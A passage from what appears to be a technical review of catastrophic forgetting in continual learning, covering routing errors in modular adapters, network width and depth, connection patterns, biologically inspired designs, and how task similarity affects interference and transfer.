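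The heads fail because none trained on images from other tasks. Adjusting every head's scores to a common scale changed accuracy by less than a point on each dataset, so mismatched scales were not the main problem. Xu and colleagues' Feature Distribution Calibration makes three corrections after training. It halves the effect of feature directions that a head's own task rarely used. If the features left outside those directions look more typical of other tasks, it lowers the head's score. If the input lies unusually close to one of the task's class prototypes, it raises the score.

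The calibration leaves the trained network unchanged, and it raised accuracy by an average of 4.39 points across eight training methods and five datasets. Xu and colleagues chose which corrections to apply to each method using results from the same five datasets, so that figure may be too high. When they applied every correction to every method, though, the average gain was 4.45 points, and accuracy improved in 35 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. They tested only networks in which all heads share one adapted encoder, so the result may not carry over to systems with separate modules.

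Mandalika, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *CREST*, describe routing errors as almost impossible to recover from. They report that a router with a single Gaussian per task sent only 49.7% of images from Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, to the right task after 11 tasks. MoE-Adapters, an earlier method in their comparison, classified 95.7% of satellite images correctly when told the task and 0.0% when it was not told.

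Their own system, CREST, is much more forgiving. The table compares routers on the same trained network, averaged over all 11 tasks:

| Router | Right task (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per task | 64.2 | 84.8 |
| Nearest of eight prototypes per task | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Eight Gaussians per task | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Trained neural network | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CREST's router | 95.4 | 89.5 |
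| True task given | 100 | 89.9 |

CREST's router also keeps eight prototypes per task. It trains a small network to predict the path from random noise to an image's features, given a prototype, and selects the task whose prototype gives the smallest prediction error.

Misrouted images can still be classified correctly. The single-Gaussian router chose the right module for only 64.2% of images, but the system's final accuracy was 84.8%, so it must have got more than half of the misrouted images right. CREST's router was 31 points more accurate than the worst router, but final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher.

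Choosing the wrong adapter in CREST degrades the features but doesn't rule out the right answer, because the router selects only a small adapter for each task, a much larger adapter handles every input, and the system always chooses among all the classes it has seen. Even so, a version of CREST without the small adapters scored 87.2%, higher than the full system with the single-Gaussian router, so the small adapters lowered the score when routing was poor.

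On FLEX, the effect of a routing mistake also depended on which tasks the router confused. Yi and colleagues took six common mistakes by PureLoRA's router and, for each one, used the wrong adapter on every input from the misrouted task. Sending one group of ImageNet classes to the adapter for another group lowered the score by 45 points, presumably because that adapter had never learned their names. But sending image questions from GQA to the adapter for VQAv2, a similar dataset, raised the score by 2.1 points. The theorem assumes that tasks are separate, which is not true of such a pair, and the "wrong" adapter may simply have learned more of the skill they share.

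HiDe-LLaVA is the extreme case of a system that loses little from misrouting. On the six-task benchmark, forcing it to use the first adapter for everything cut matching from 99.7% to 16.7% but lowered its score by only 0.2 points. Its router controls only the top layer of the model, and the layers below use an equal average of all the adapters. This design also makes the modules less useful. Even with perfect routing, HiDe-LLaVA scored 45.3 on FLEX, while the other three systems scored between 58 and 60.

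## Does the shape of the network itself change how much it forgets?

A network's shape can affect how much it forgets, even when it trains by plain gradient descent and nothing protects its weights. Researchers often call this shape "topology", a word that can mean the network's wiring, a graph of stored prototypes that records which kinds of data lie close together, or a map whose nodes are places or tasks. Most of the evidence concerns wiring, and it is mixed.

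### Wide networks and deep networks

*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of different widths, meaning different numbers of units per layer, on sequences of tasks without any protection against forgetting. On five tasks of handwritten digits, with a different rotation angle for each task, widening the two hidden layers from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. On Split CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks and the task identity given, making a 10-layer image network eight times as wide cut forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also scored higher on each new task, so learning less does not explain why they forgot less.

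Adding layers did not help. The table compares networks with similar numbers of weights:

| Benchmark | Shape | Weights | Final average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 8 layers, 256 units each | 664,000 | 70.4 | 32.1 |
| Rotated digits | 2 layers, 512 units each | 670,000 | 72.6 | 29.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 layers, 3 times the base width | 3.6 million | 49.4 | 36.2 |
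| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 layers, 8 times the base width | 3.7 million | 59.7 | 29.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues offer several explanations. One starts from what a single training step on task B does to the loss on task A:

$$L_A(w') - L_A(w) = -\eta\,\nabla L_A(\tilde{w}) \cdot \nabla L_B(w)$$

Here w and w′ are the weights before and after the step, and w̃ is a point between them. If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step does no damage. In the two-weight model, task A depends only on the sum of the weights. Training on the input (1, 0) changes only one weight, so the sum changes. Training on (1, −1) would raise one weight by as much as it lowered the other, leaving the sum and task A unaffected. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to right angles.

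Wider networks also stayed closer to the weights that had solved the first task. Theory predicts this for extremely wide networks, which train in a "lazy" regime where the weights and internal representations barely change. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that depth has the opposite effect, because the gradient passes through the weights of every later layer before it reaches an early one and can grow on the way. In their digit experiments, the first layer's gradient was almost three times as large with eight layers as with two.

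A network's shape can affect how much it forgets, even when two networks can compute exactly the same functions. Suppose task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0) and task B is to output 2 for (0, 1). The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns B by changing only w₂, so it forgets nothing. If both inputs instead pass through a single hidden unit, the output is v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and setting all three weights to 1 solves A. Training on B then raises v and w₂ together until both reach about 1.41. Because both tasks use v, the answer for A also rises from 1 to about 1.41. Mirzadeh and colleagues prove that pairs of tasks like this exist, and that a hidden layer that is too narrow can make the forgetting worse.

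Other studies found less benefit from width. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) varied the width of three kinds of image network on two tasks made from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wider networks learned each task better, but their accuracy on the first task fell by about the same amount whatever their width. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training networks to high accuracy increased forgetting, because accuracy then had further to fall. It also found that weights moved a lot even in networks wider than those used in practice, so the lazy regime is a doubtful explanation for any benefit at ordinary sizes.

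The amount of training may explain some of the disagreement. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five passes through each task's data, while the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 30, enough to fit the training data perfectly. Widening a network is also an inefficient way to reduce forgetting, as Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves say. Going from 32 to 2,048 units gave the digit network about 220 times as many weights and reduced forgetting by 10 points.

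### The same number of weights in different shapes

Lu and colleagues ran the ResNet-18 test described earlier, with its ten class-incremental tasks and stored images, on networks of other shapes, and held the number of weights at about 11 million. The figures are averages over five task orders, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Network | New-task accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Relative forgetting (%) |
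|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (18 layers) | 86.41 ± 0.60 | 35.76 ± 1.62 | 41.09 ± 2.08 |
| 10 layers, wider | 83.44 ± 0.84 | 33.16 ± 1.28 | 39.15 ± 2.06 |
| 18 layers, wider input to the classifier | 84.64 ± 0.43 | 34.17 ± 2.03 | 39.97 ± 2.71 |
| 26 layers, narrower | 86.68 ± 0.70 | 36.02 ± 1.79 | 41.20 ± 2.37 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that depth favours plasticity and width favours stability. The evidence about depth is weak, since the 26-layer network differs from ResNet-18 by less than the spread between runs on every measure. The 10-layer network was about 3 points less accurate on new tasks and forgot 2.6 points less. But subtracting forgetting from new-task accuracy gives a rough estimate of each network's final accuracy on old tasks, which is between 50% and 51% for all four. The wide network seems to have started from a lower peak accuracy and ended with about the same accuracy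 on old tasks as the others.

The effect was much larger in a small fully connected network on Split MNIST. Going from four layers to three, at equal size, lowered forgetting from 42.1 to 26.8 points and new-task accuracy from 84.2% to 79.2%. Subtracting forgetting from new-task accuracy gives about 52% for the shallow network and 42% for the standard one, so here the shallow network did retain more. In a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, the wide and shallow version differed from the standard one by about one point or less on both measures.

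### A deep network that teaches a wide one

Lu and colleagues' Dual-Arch uses one network of each shape. The plastic learner has ResNet-18's 18 layers but is about two thirds as wide. The stable learner is as wide as ResNet-18 but has half as many building blocks and a wider input to the classifier. The two divide the work of learning and remembering, like the fast and slow pairs described earlier.

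When a task arrives, the plastic learner trains on it first, with no concern for what it forgets. The system then freezes it, and the stable learner trains with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{labels}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{teacher}} + L_{\text{old}}$$

The first term measures errors against the correct labels, and the second measures how far the stable learner's output probabilities are from the plastic learner's. The third protects old tasks using whichever method the designer chooses, so Dual-Arch can work with many existing methods. Only the stable learner runs at test time.

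Lu and colleagues added Dual-Arch to five class-incremental methods. These are the results on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, where the weights include every network that a method has to keep:

| Method | Final accuracy, ResNet-18 | Final accuracy, Dual-Arch | Forgetting, ResNet-18 | Forgetting, Dual-Arch | Weights in millions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 54.9 | 57.7 | 27.8 | 23.6 | 22.4 → 15.1 |
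| WA | 57.0 | 59.8 | 23.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 → 15.1 |
| DER | 61.8 | 66.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 112.2 → 55.9 |
| Foster | 58.7 | 61.2 | 27.4 | 18.2 | 22.5 → 15.4 |
| MEMO | 58.5 | 65.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 87.2 → 53.1 |

Final accuracy also rose in every case on three other benchmarks, and forgetting fell in all but one. The exception was WA learning CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, where forgetting rose from 19.1 to 24.9 points. Final accuracy still improved by 8 points, so the method must have learned new tasks much better than before.

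Lu and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the networks' shapes by swapping the networks and scoring each version by its average accuracy over the whole sequence. Averaged across the five methods, the full system scored 72.9%, the stable learner alone 70.3%, and a pair of wide, shallow networks 72.3%. Having a teacher therefore added at least 2 points, while giving the teacher a deep, narrow shape added only 0.65. Two deep, narrow networks scored 71.2%, so the stable learner's shape mattered more than the teacher's.

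Training took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as with a single ResNet-18, because the teacher has to finish training before the student can start.

### Which units connect to which

Networks of the same size can also differ in their pattern of connections. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, compared several patterns in simulated electrical circuits. Two nodes receive input voltages, the voltage at a third is the output, and training adjusts how well each link conducts. Task A asks for an output of 1 when the inputs are (1, 0) and 0 when they are (0, 1). Task B asks for the reverse. Each circuit had 80 nodes, about 240 links and 500 training steps per task. Forgetting here is the rise in the loss on A:

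| Pattern of links | Forgetting | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world (local links and a few shortcuts) | 0.529 | 0.062 |
| Random | 0.391 | 0.110 |
| Geometric (nearby nodes linked) | 0.344 | 0.173 |
| Scale-free (a few hubs with many links) | 0.228 | 0.229 |

Small-world circuits learned B best and forgot A most, and scale-free circuits did the opposite. It would be a mistake to conclude that hubs protect memory. The output of such a circuit is always a weighted average of the two inputs, so if it is p for (1, 0), it must be 1 − p for (0, 1). Task A needs p to be 1 and task B needs it to be 0. The loss on A is then (1 − p)² and the loss on B is p², which means that after training on B

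$$L_A = \left(1 - \sqrt{L_B}\right)^2$$

In one run Ibrahim reports, the loss on B ended at 0.088, for which the formula predicts a loss on A of 0.495. The measured value was 0.494. Circuits stay on this curve however they are wired, and the pattern of links can change only how far along it a circuit gets in 500 steps. Training time had a similar effect. With 300 steps per task, forgetting was between 0.2 and 0.25 in random circuits of 40 to 320 nodes, and with 3,000 steps it was about 0.8 at every size.

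A fairer test of wiring needs compatible tasks, so that one network can perform them all. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, used a test in which simulated animals learn which foods are safe. Each season has four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and summer and winter alternate every five days for three years. An animal that remembers the summer foods when summer returns does better than one that has to relearn them.

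An evolutionary algorithm designed the animals' small networks over 20,000 generations by copying the best ones with random changes. One version of the experiment selected networks for performance only. The other also favoured networks with fewer connections, because connections use up resources in real brains. Networks from the second version had a median of about 36 connections, compared with 82 in the first, and were more modular, meaning that they had clusters with dense links inside and few links between them. They scored 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the others, on a scale where eating everything or nothing scores 0.5.

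To test whether memory explained the difference, Ellefsen and colleagues randomised the learned connections at every change of season. Both kinds of network then scored 0.91. This was an improvement for the denser networks, which suggests that what they learned in one season had been interfering with their performance in the next.

Modularity was not enough without special neurons that could switch learning on or off at particular connections. In networks that lacked them, neither version scored above 0.72. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity may also have helped directly. The task was also favourable, because summer and winter foods had separate input units. According to a follow-up, *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, the evolved networks did not develop a separate module for each task. In the 2015 experiment,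 a separate module for reward signals appeared in 31% of runs with a connection cost and 4% of runs without.

Designers can also cut connections by hand. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) gave each class its own isolated pathway through the hidden layers of a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. The network classified handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy, the same as a fully connected version, using 272,000 weights instead of 460,000. Bazhenov and colleagues argue that the separation also protects against forgetting. As with any frozen module, that protection can fail if the shared layers before the pathways keep training.

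### Two ideas from biology

Fruit flies learn smells one after another without losing the earlier ones. About 50 types of input neuron feed some 2,000 cells, each of which connects to about six inputs, apparently at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most strongly excited cells. Learning happens only in the connections from these cells to the output neurons.

Zou, Zang and Ji (2025), in *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, built a model of this circuit in which 20 of the 2,000 cells (1%) stay active. With ten output neurons, a smell changes at most 200 of the 20,000 trainable weights. If two smells activated unrelated sets of 20 cells, the sets would share 0.2 of a cell on average, so learning one smell would rarely change the weights used for another. Similar smells activate overlapping sets, so they can still share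 some learning.

French's review found that sparse codes reduced both interference and generalisation, and the fly model has a similar trade-off. When Zou and colleagues let more cells stay active, the model forgot more but learned new smells better, up to a point. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate level of activity. Increasing the total number of cells improved both stability and plasticity, with little further gain beyond the fly's ratio of about 40 cells per input.

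They then placed an enlarged version, with 30,000 cells, on top of a frozen pretrained image network and compared it with a network that connected the image features directly to the outputs. With plain gradient descent, the enlarged version raised class-incremental accuracy by 22% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on a set of bird photographs. With synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty, the gains were 8% and 15%. For 100 classes, the comparison network has 76,800 trainable weights and the fly version has 3 million, so part of the gain may come from size. The design also depends on good frozen features, because only the output weights are trained.

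The other idea concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Wilmes and Clopath (2023), in *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, point out that switching off learning across a whole neuron keeps a network stable but doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the neuron can no longer learn. They propose that the brain switches learning on and off separately in different parts of a neuron.

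In a 2026 model by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues, simulated neurons have several branches, according to *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the Munich research cluster involved in the work. Inhibition that depends on the context opens some branches to learning and protects the rest. A neuron can therefore use different branches to belong to several overlapping groups, each storing a different memory. The model could recall a group from partial input and use sound to tell apart images that looked ambiguous on their own.

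This is parameter isolation at a finer scale, using branches instead of modules. It also needs an equivalent of the router, because the inhibition must open the right branches in the right context. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that the mechanism still needs experimental confirmation.

### A graph of prototypes

In other work, "topology" describes the data rather than the network. A network trained on images maps each one to a point in a feature space, where classes form clusters, some close together and others far apart. When the network trains on new classes, the points move, and old clusters may overlap.

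*Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) introduced TOPIC, a method that aims to preserve this arrangement in an especially hard case, where each new class comes with only a few training images. TOPIC represents the feature space with a "neural gas", a graph whose vertices each have a position, called a centroid, and spread out to cover the data like gas filling a container.

The edges come from a rule called competitive Hebbian learning. For each training example, the rule finds the two nearest vertices and connects them. Suppose there is one feature and the vertices lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11. An example at 0.4 connects 0 to 1, and one at 10.3 connects 10 to 11. Only an example between 5 and 6 would connect 1 to 10. Edges that no example renews eventually expire. The remaining edges therefore show which regions the data connect, which a list of class averages would not record.

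*Exemplar-Based Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2022) describes how TOPIC adds vertices and edges to the graph for new classes and trains with two extra loss terms. An anchor term penalises any shift in the old vertices, so that old classes keep their places. A "min-max" term is meant to stop the network from memorising the few new images. It draws a new image's features towards the vertex for its class and keeps that vertex apart from neighbours that belong to other classes.

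So TOPIC is partly a penalty method. It lets the weights change as long as the old classes stay where they were in feature space, much as learning without forgetting protects a network's outputs.

TOPIC's graph has not been enough to make it competitive with the best methods when data are plentiful. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) tested TOPIC on 100 classes of photographs with 500 training images each, starting from 60 classes and adding five at a time, and found that it lagged well behind the leading methods. TOPIC was designed for a different setting, with only a few training images.

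### A map of places

*ATLAS* (Lawlor and Brown, 2026) gives agents that navigate mazes a graph whose nodes are places. It adds a node when the agent is far enough from every stored one, and draws an arrow from one node to another whenever the agent moves from the first to the second. Existing nodes never move. The map is separate from the record of where the reward is, so when the goal moves, the agent keeps the map and only has to find the new goal. A planner picks the shortest path through the map, and a small neural network, trained in the usual way, chooses the movements from one node to the next.

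Lawlor and Brown moved the goal and later moved it back. In a maze with continuous movement, the agent still had the route and reached the old goal slightly sooner than it had the first time. But its performance then varied more and settled at a lower level, because the small network had partly forgotten how to make the movements. In a simpler grid world, the agent did better once the goal moved back than it had originally, because it had meanwhile found a shortcut and added it to the map.

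Freezing the nodes was essential. In a version where they could shift towards new data, some drifted into walls, and the agent could not reliably reach even the first goal. The standard learning algorithms in the comparison never learned the first task in the time allowed, so the experiment cannot show how much less ATLAS forgets than they do.

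## When does keeping tasks apart help, and when does it hurt?

How much a system gains or loses by keeping tasks apart depends on how similar the tasks are. Two somewhat similar tasks can interfere with each other more than two unrelated ones.

Suppose the two-weight model has learned task A, which is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with weights (1, 0). If task B is identical, training on it changes nothing. If B is to output 1 for (0, 1), training raises only the second weight, and the output for A stays correct. If B is to output 1 for (0.5, 0.87), an input of the same length that points partly in A's direction, the model initially outputs 0.5. Training then moves the weights along this input to (1.25, 0.43), which raises the output for A to 1.25. The error on A after learning B is c(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. This is zero when the inputs are identical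 or at right angles, and largest at c = 0.5.

### Reusing a unit or recruiting a new one

The same pattern appears in networks with hidden units. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) defined each task with a "teacher", a fixed network with random weights that supplied the correct answers. A "student" network learned to copy one teacher and then another. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so the student had room for both tasks. When the teacher changed, the student kept its first-layer weights and received a new output layer. Lee and colleagues varied the overlap between the two teachers' first-layer weights from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

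Forgetting was greatest when the tasks overlapped to an intermediate degree. With identical teachers, the error on the first task rose quickly after the switch but then largely recovered. With unrelated teachers, it stayed low for a while and then rose only a little. Students also learned the second task faster at first when it was similar to the first, but only students whose tasks were nearly unrelated mastered it. The others got stuck, although a student starting from random weights would have learned the same task without trouble.

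Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the forgetting to individual units. After the first task, one of the student's units had specialised and the other was almost idle. Training only the idle unit on the second task would have avoided forgetting, and this nearly happened when the tasks were unrelated. When the tasks were identical, the student kept using the specialised unit, which did no harm. When the tasks were moderately similar, it adapted the specialised unit to the new task and used the idle unit to make up the difference, which damaged the old skill. A network trained on blended sets of clothing images also reused more of its old units when the tasks were more alike.

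Freezing the specialised unit should therefore help most when tasks are moderately similar. Lee and colleagues came close to testing this with a very strong EWC penalty, which they compare to freezing a unit. The student then learned in much the same way however similar the tasks were, so it could no longer benefit when they were identical. Interleaved replay worked far better than EWC for identical and unrelated tasks but worse in part of the middle range. In that part, even resetting the student and training it on both tasks from scratch worked better than continuing from the old solution with replay.

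### Learning a rule, then another, then returning

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and networks the same test. Participants learned the summer and winter locations of six imaginary plants on a planet, shown as positions on a ring. The rule was a fixed angle between the two locations. If the rule was 120°, every plant's winter position lay 120° clockwise from its summer position.

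Participants had 120 trials on six plants (task A), then 120 trials on six new plants (task B), and then returned to the first six. Nobody told them that the task had changed. In task B, the rule stayed the same for the Same group, shifted by 30° for the Near group, and shifted by 180° for the Far group. On the return to A, participants received feedback only about summer, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using. The analysis covered 305 people, each paired with a small two-layer network that trained on the same sequence of trials, repeated 100 times.

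Accuracy is 1 minus the error as a fraction of 180°. Transfer is the accuracy on the new plants' winter positions when they first appear, minus the accuracy on the old plants' winter positions at the end of task A. A learner who mastered A and kept applying its rule would score 0 in the Same group, −0.17 in the Near group and −1 in the Far group. Random guesses are off by 90° on average, so a learner who mastered A but then started afresh would score about −0.5.

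To measure interference, Holton and colleagues took φ, the angle between a learner's winter answer and the plant's summer position, for each trial after the return to A. They then fitted a mixture of two bell curves wrapped around a circle:

$$p(\phi) = (1-\pi_B)\,\mathrm{VM}(\phi;\theta_A,\kappa) + \pi_B\,\mathrm{VM}(\phi;\theta_B,\kappa)$$

The VM curves are centred on rule A (θ_A) and rule B (θ_B), and κ sets how narrow they are. Interference is π_B, the share of answers that follow rule B. π_B has no meaning in the Same group because the two rules are equal.

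The networks' transfer was about −0.04 in the Same group, −0.17 in the Near group and −0.98 in the Far group, so they began task B by applying rule A. When they returned to task A, the Near networks applied rule B to the old plants, with an interference of 1.0, while the Far networks went back to rule A. Each plant had its own input unit, so training on new plants could not change the input weights of the old ones, and the interference must have come from changes to the output weights. In the Near group, the network represented both sets of plants along the same hidden directions, so adjusting the output weights for the new rule also changed its answers for the old plants. In the Far group, the network learned separate hidden directions for the new plants, at 90° to the old ones.

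People showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Transfer was about 0.24 higher in the Same group and about 0.18 higher in the Near group than in the Far group. Interference was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group, excluding 28 people who never learned rule B.

The Near group's average combines two patterns of behaviour. Of the group's 80 remaining members, 38 used rule B on the old plants and 42 went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first set "lumpers" and the second "splitters".

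### Rich and lazy networks

Networks can show the same split, depending on the size of their weights before training. Take a network with one hidden unit that outputs vwx and is trained to output 1 when x = 1. If w starts at 10 and v at 0, gradient descent raises v to about 0.1 and barely changes w, which ends at 10.0005. If w starts at 0.01 instead, both weights have to grow to about 1, so w becomes 100 times larger.

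Large starting weights lead to lazy learning, in which the network learns almost entirely by adjusting its output weights. In a lazy network with many units, the hidden layer keeps its random, high-dimensional code, which spreads different inputs far apart. Small starting weights lead to rich learning, in which the network builds its hidden code during training. That code tends to be low-dimensional because it captures mainly the structure the task needs.

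Holton and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the Near task and compared them with the two groups of people:

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | high by definition | low by definition | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Transfer to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position was never shown | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
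| Accuracy on summer positions in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Correct recall of when a plant first appeared | 76% | 90% | – | – |
| Angle between the two tasks' hidden codes | – | – | 0.5° | 75° |

The lumpers generalised better and the splitters remembered individual plants better, so neither group was simply trying harder. It is unknown whether people would fall into the same groups on another task, and the experiment did not record brain activity. Holton and colleagues also tried networks with EWC, replay and modules, but none reproduced the splitters' mix of low interference and poor generalisation as well as the lazy networks did.

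Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, found that partial overlap was similarly harmful in brains and networks. Their network learned faster when two tasks relied on identical dimensions and had similar structures, but showed interference when the dimensions were similar rather than identical.

### Two modules against one network

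A lazy network already keeps tasks fairly separate, so modules may add little to it. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, tested this with Holton and colleagues' task and the same 305 training schedules. They compared a single recurrent network of 50 units, in which the units' activity feeds back into them at the next step, with two unconnected recurrent modules of 25 units each. One module received task A's plants and the other received task B's, and both fed the same output layer.

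Korte and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, for a total of about 3,050 networks. The single and modular networks had the same number of units, but the single network had 3,100 input and recurrent weights and the modular one had 1,850. They measured dimensionality as the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in hidden activity.

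With large initial weights, both designs had high-dimensional hidden codes and performed about equally well. With smaller initial weights, dimensionality fell in both designs and interference rose in the single network. The modular network's interference stayed low at every scale. Modules therefore helped only in the low-dimensional, rich regime, and only when the two rules differed.

The single network's accuracy when it returned to A fell most in the Far group, which seems to contradict Holton and colleagues. The scoring explains part of the discrepancy. Switching entirely to rule B lowers accuracy by only 0.17 when the rules are 30° apart, whereas using rule B on just one trial in five lowers it by 0.2 when they are 180° apart. But Korte and colleagues also found more interference in the Far group as the weights shrank, so their recurrent networks may have been worse at separating the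 tasks by themselves.

The modular network was stable, but its transfer was low however similar the tasks were. Its design makes this trade-off almost inevitable. While the network trains on task B, module A receives no input and has no bias terms, so its activity is zero and none of its weights change. The only trainable parameters the two tasks share are the output layer's four bias terms. Korte and colleagues argue that the common output layer couples the modules, but in the network they describe, it can hardly do so. The experiment therefore shows when a single network has problems that two separate networks would avoid.

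Korte and colleagues also report that the modular network's hidden codes overlapped for similar tasks and moved apart for dissimilar ones. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because tasks that activate different units have codes at right angles, however similar their rules are. The two versions of the study also give conflicting descriptions of the measure. The earlier one, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), describes the largest angle between two groups of inputs, split by a feature of the stimulus. The later version's appendix describes the smallest angle between groups split by task. The result on interference does not depend on these angles.

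### What the modules were told

In one variation, Korte and colleagues kept the two modules unconnected but sent every input to both. The benefit shrank, and the tasks' hidden representations overlapped more. Each module was then learning both tasks, so it had the same problem as a small single network. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from sending each task to its own module, which requires knowing which task each input belongs to.

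Connecting the modules did less damage, and the modular network kept its advantage with up to half of the possible links between them. Its hidden codes overlapped more, however, when every link was present. The main result also held for modules of 6 to 50 units and for one to three recurrent layers, so a simple difference in capacity is unlikely to explain it.

The test was also easy for modules because it had only two tasks and each plant belonged to just one of them, so the input revealed the task, as it did for the summer and winter foods in the evolved modular networks. Changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, as Korte and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment cannot show that dimensionality itself causes the difference.

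### Rich learning in larger networks

Evidence from larger networks supports the link between rich learning and forgetting, though it does not test modules. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained image networks up to 4,096 units wide with a setting that runs from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Korte and colleagues' weight scale runs the other way, with small values being rich.

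On Split CIFAR-10, forgetting stayed low as learning became richer, up to a threshold, and then rose sharply. Final accuracy was best at a richness setting of about 0.1, whatever the network's width. Richer learning was always better when the networks trained on all the data at once, so the harm came from learning the tasks in sequence. The sharp rise in forgetting may partly reflect the training method, because the learning rate increased with the square of the richness setting.

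These results help explain why the studies of network width described earlier disagree. Widening a network reduced forgetting only when it also made learning lazier, and longer training moves a network away from the lazy regime.

The best setting also moved towards fully rich learning as the tasks became more alike. On small photographs divided into tasks with many classes each, more feature learning eventually reduced forgetting, because features from the first task also served the later ones. Graldi and colleagues call this a pretraining effect. Frozen base networks with adapters rely on a similar reuse of general features.

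### Two kinds of similarity

Tasks can resemble each other in their inputs or in what the network has to do with them. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out the effect of each in a linear network with many more inputs than the tasks have underlying variables. Let f be the similarity of the input features and r the similarity of the readouts, which turn those features into answers. Both run from 0 to 1, and on average

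$$\text{transfer} = f(2r - f), \qquad \text{retention} = 1 - f^2\left(f^2 - 2fr + 1\right)$$

Transfer measures how well a network that has learned A performs on B before any training on B, and retention measures how well it still performs on A after training on B. On both scales, 1 is perfect, 0 is the level of an untrained network, and negative values are worse than untrained. When r = 1, the loss of retention is f²(1 − f)², the square of the error in the two-weight example.

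Hiratani also tested a simple form of separation, which switches on a random share α of the input units for each task. This replaces f with αf in both formulas. The table compares full sharing with α = 0.5:

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer, shared | Transfer, half the units | Retention, shared | Retention, half the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 |
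| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.69 |

Separation helps most when familiar inputs need new answers, as in the bottom two rows, where it improves both transfer and retention. When new inputs need familiar answers, sharing does little harm, and separation mainly reduces transfer. A smaller α still brings retention close to 1 and transfer close to 0.

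If the similarities are unknown and every combination is equally likely, using three quarters of the units gives the best average transfer, 0.19 against 0.17 for full sharing, and raises average retention from 0.72 to 0.85. A little separation is therefore a reasonable default in this model, but almost complete protection of old tasks removes nearly all the transfer.

These results cast doubt on digit images with shuffled pixels as a test of structural methods, because tasks that change the inputs but keep the same outputs are among the easier cases. In Hiratani's tests on digits, a nonlinear network forgot more when the required outputs changed than when the pixels were shuffled.

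A weight penalty can also limit forgetting without separating the tasks. In the linear model, a penalty built from the full Fisher matrix preserved performance on the old task almost perfectly without reducing transfer, as long as the two tasks' features were not identical. The diagonal version that EWC uses was much less reliable in that model, though in the digit network it performed nearly as well as a better approximation.

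A system could instead set how far to separate tasks after a brief trial. Hiratani's adaptive version tests the old task's units on the new task and measures the error as a fraction of an untrained network's error. If the fraction is 0.2, it keeps the old units with a probability of 80% and otherwise picks a new random set. This improved average transfer with a fairly small loss in retention.

Such a trial measures how much sharing helps the new task, but not how much it could harm the old one. A learner that applied rule A to Holton and colleagues' Near task would have a squared error of about 27% of the untrained level, so the method would keep the old units 73% of the time. But rich networks that shared their hidden code on that task overwrote rule A completely. Methods that reuse frozen modules avoid this damage, although a bad choice can still waste storage or slow the new task.

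## Does a network that protects old knowledge stay able to learn?

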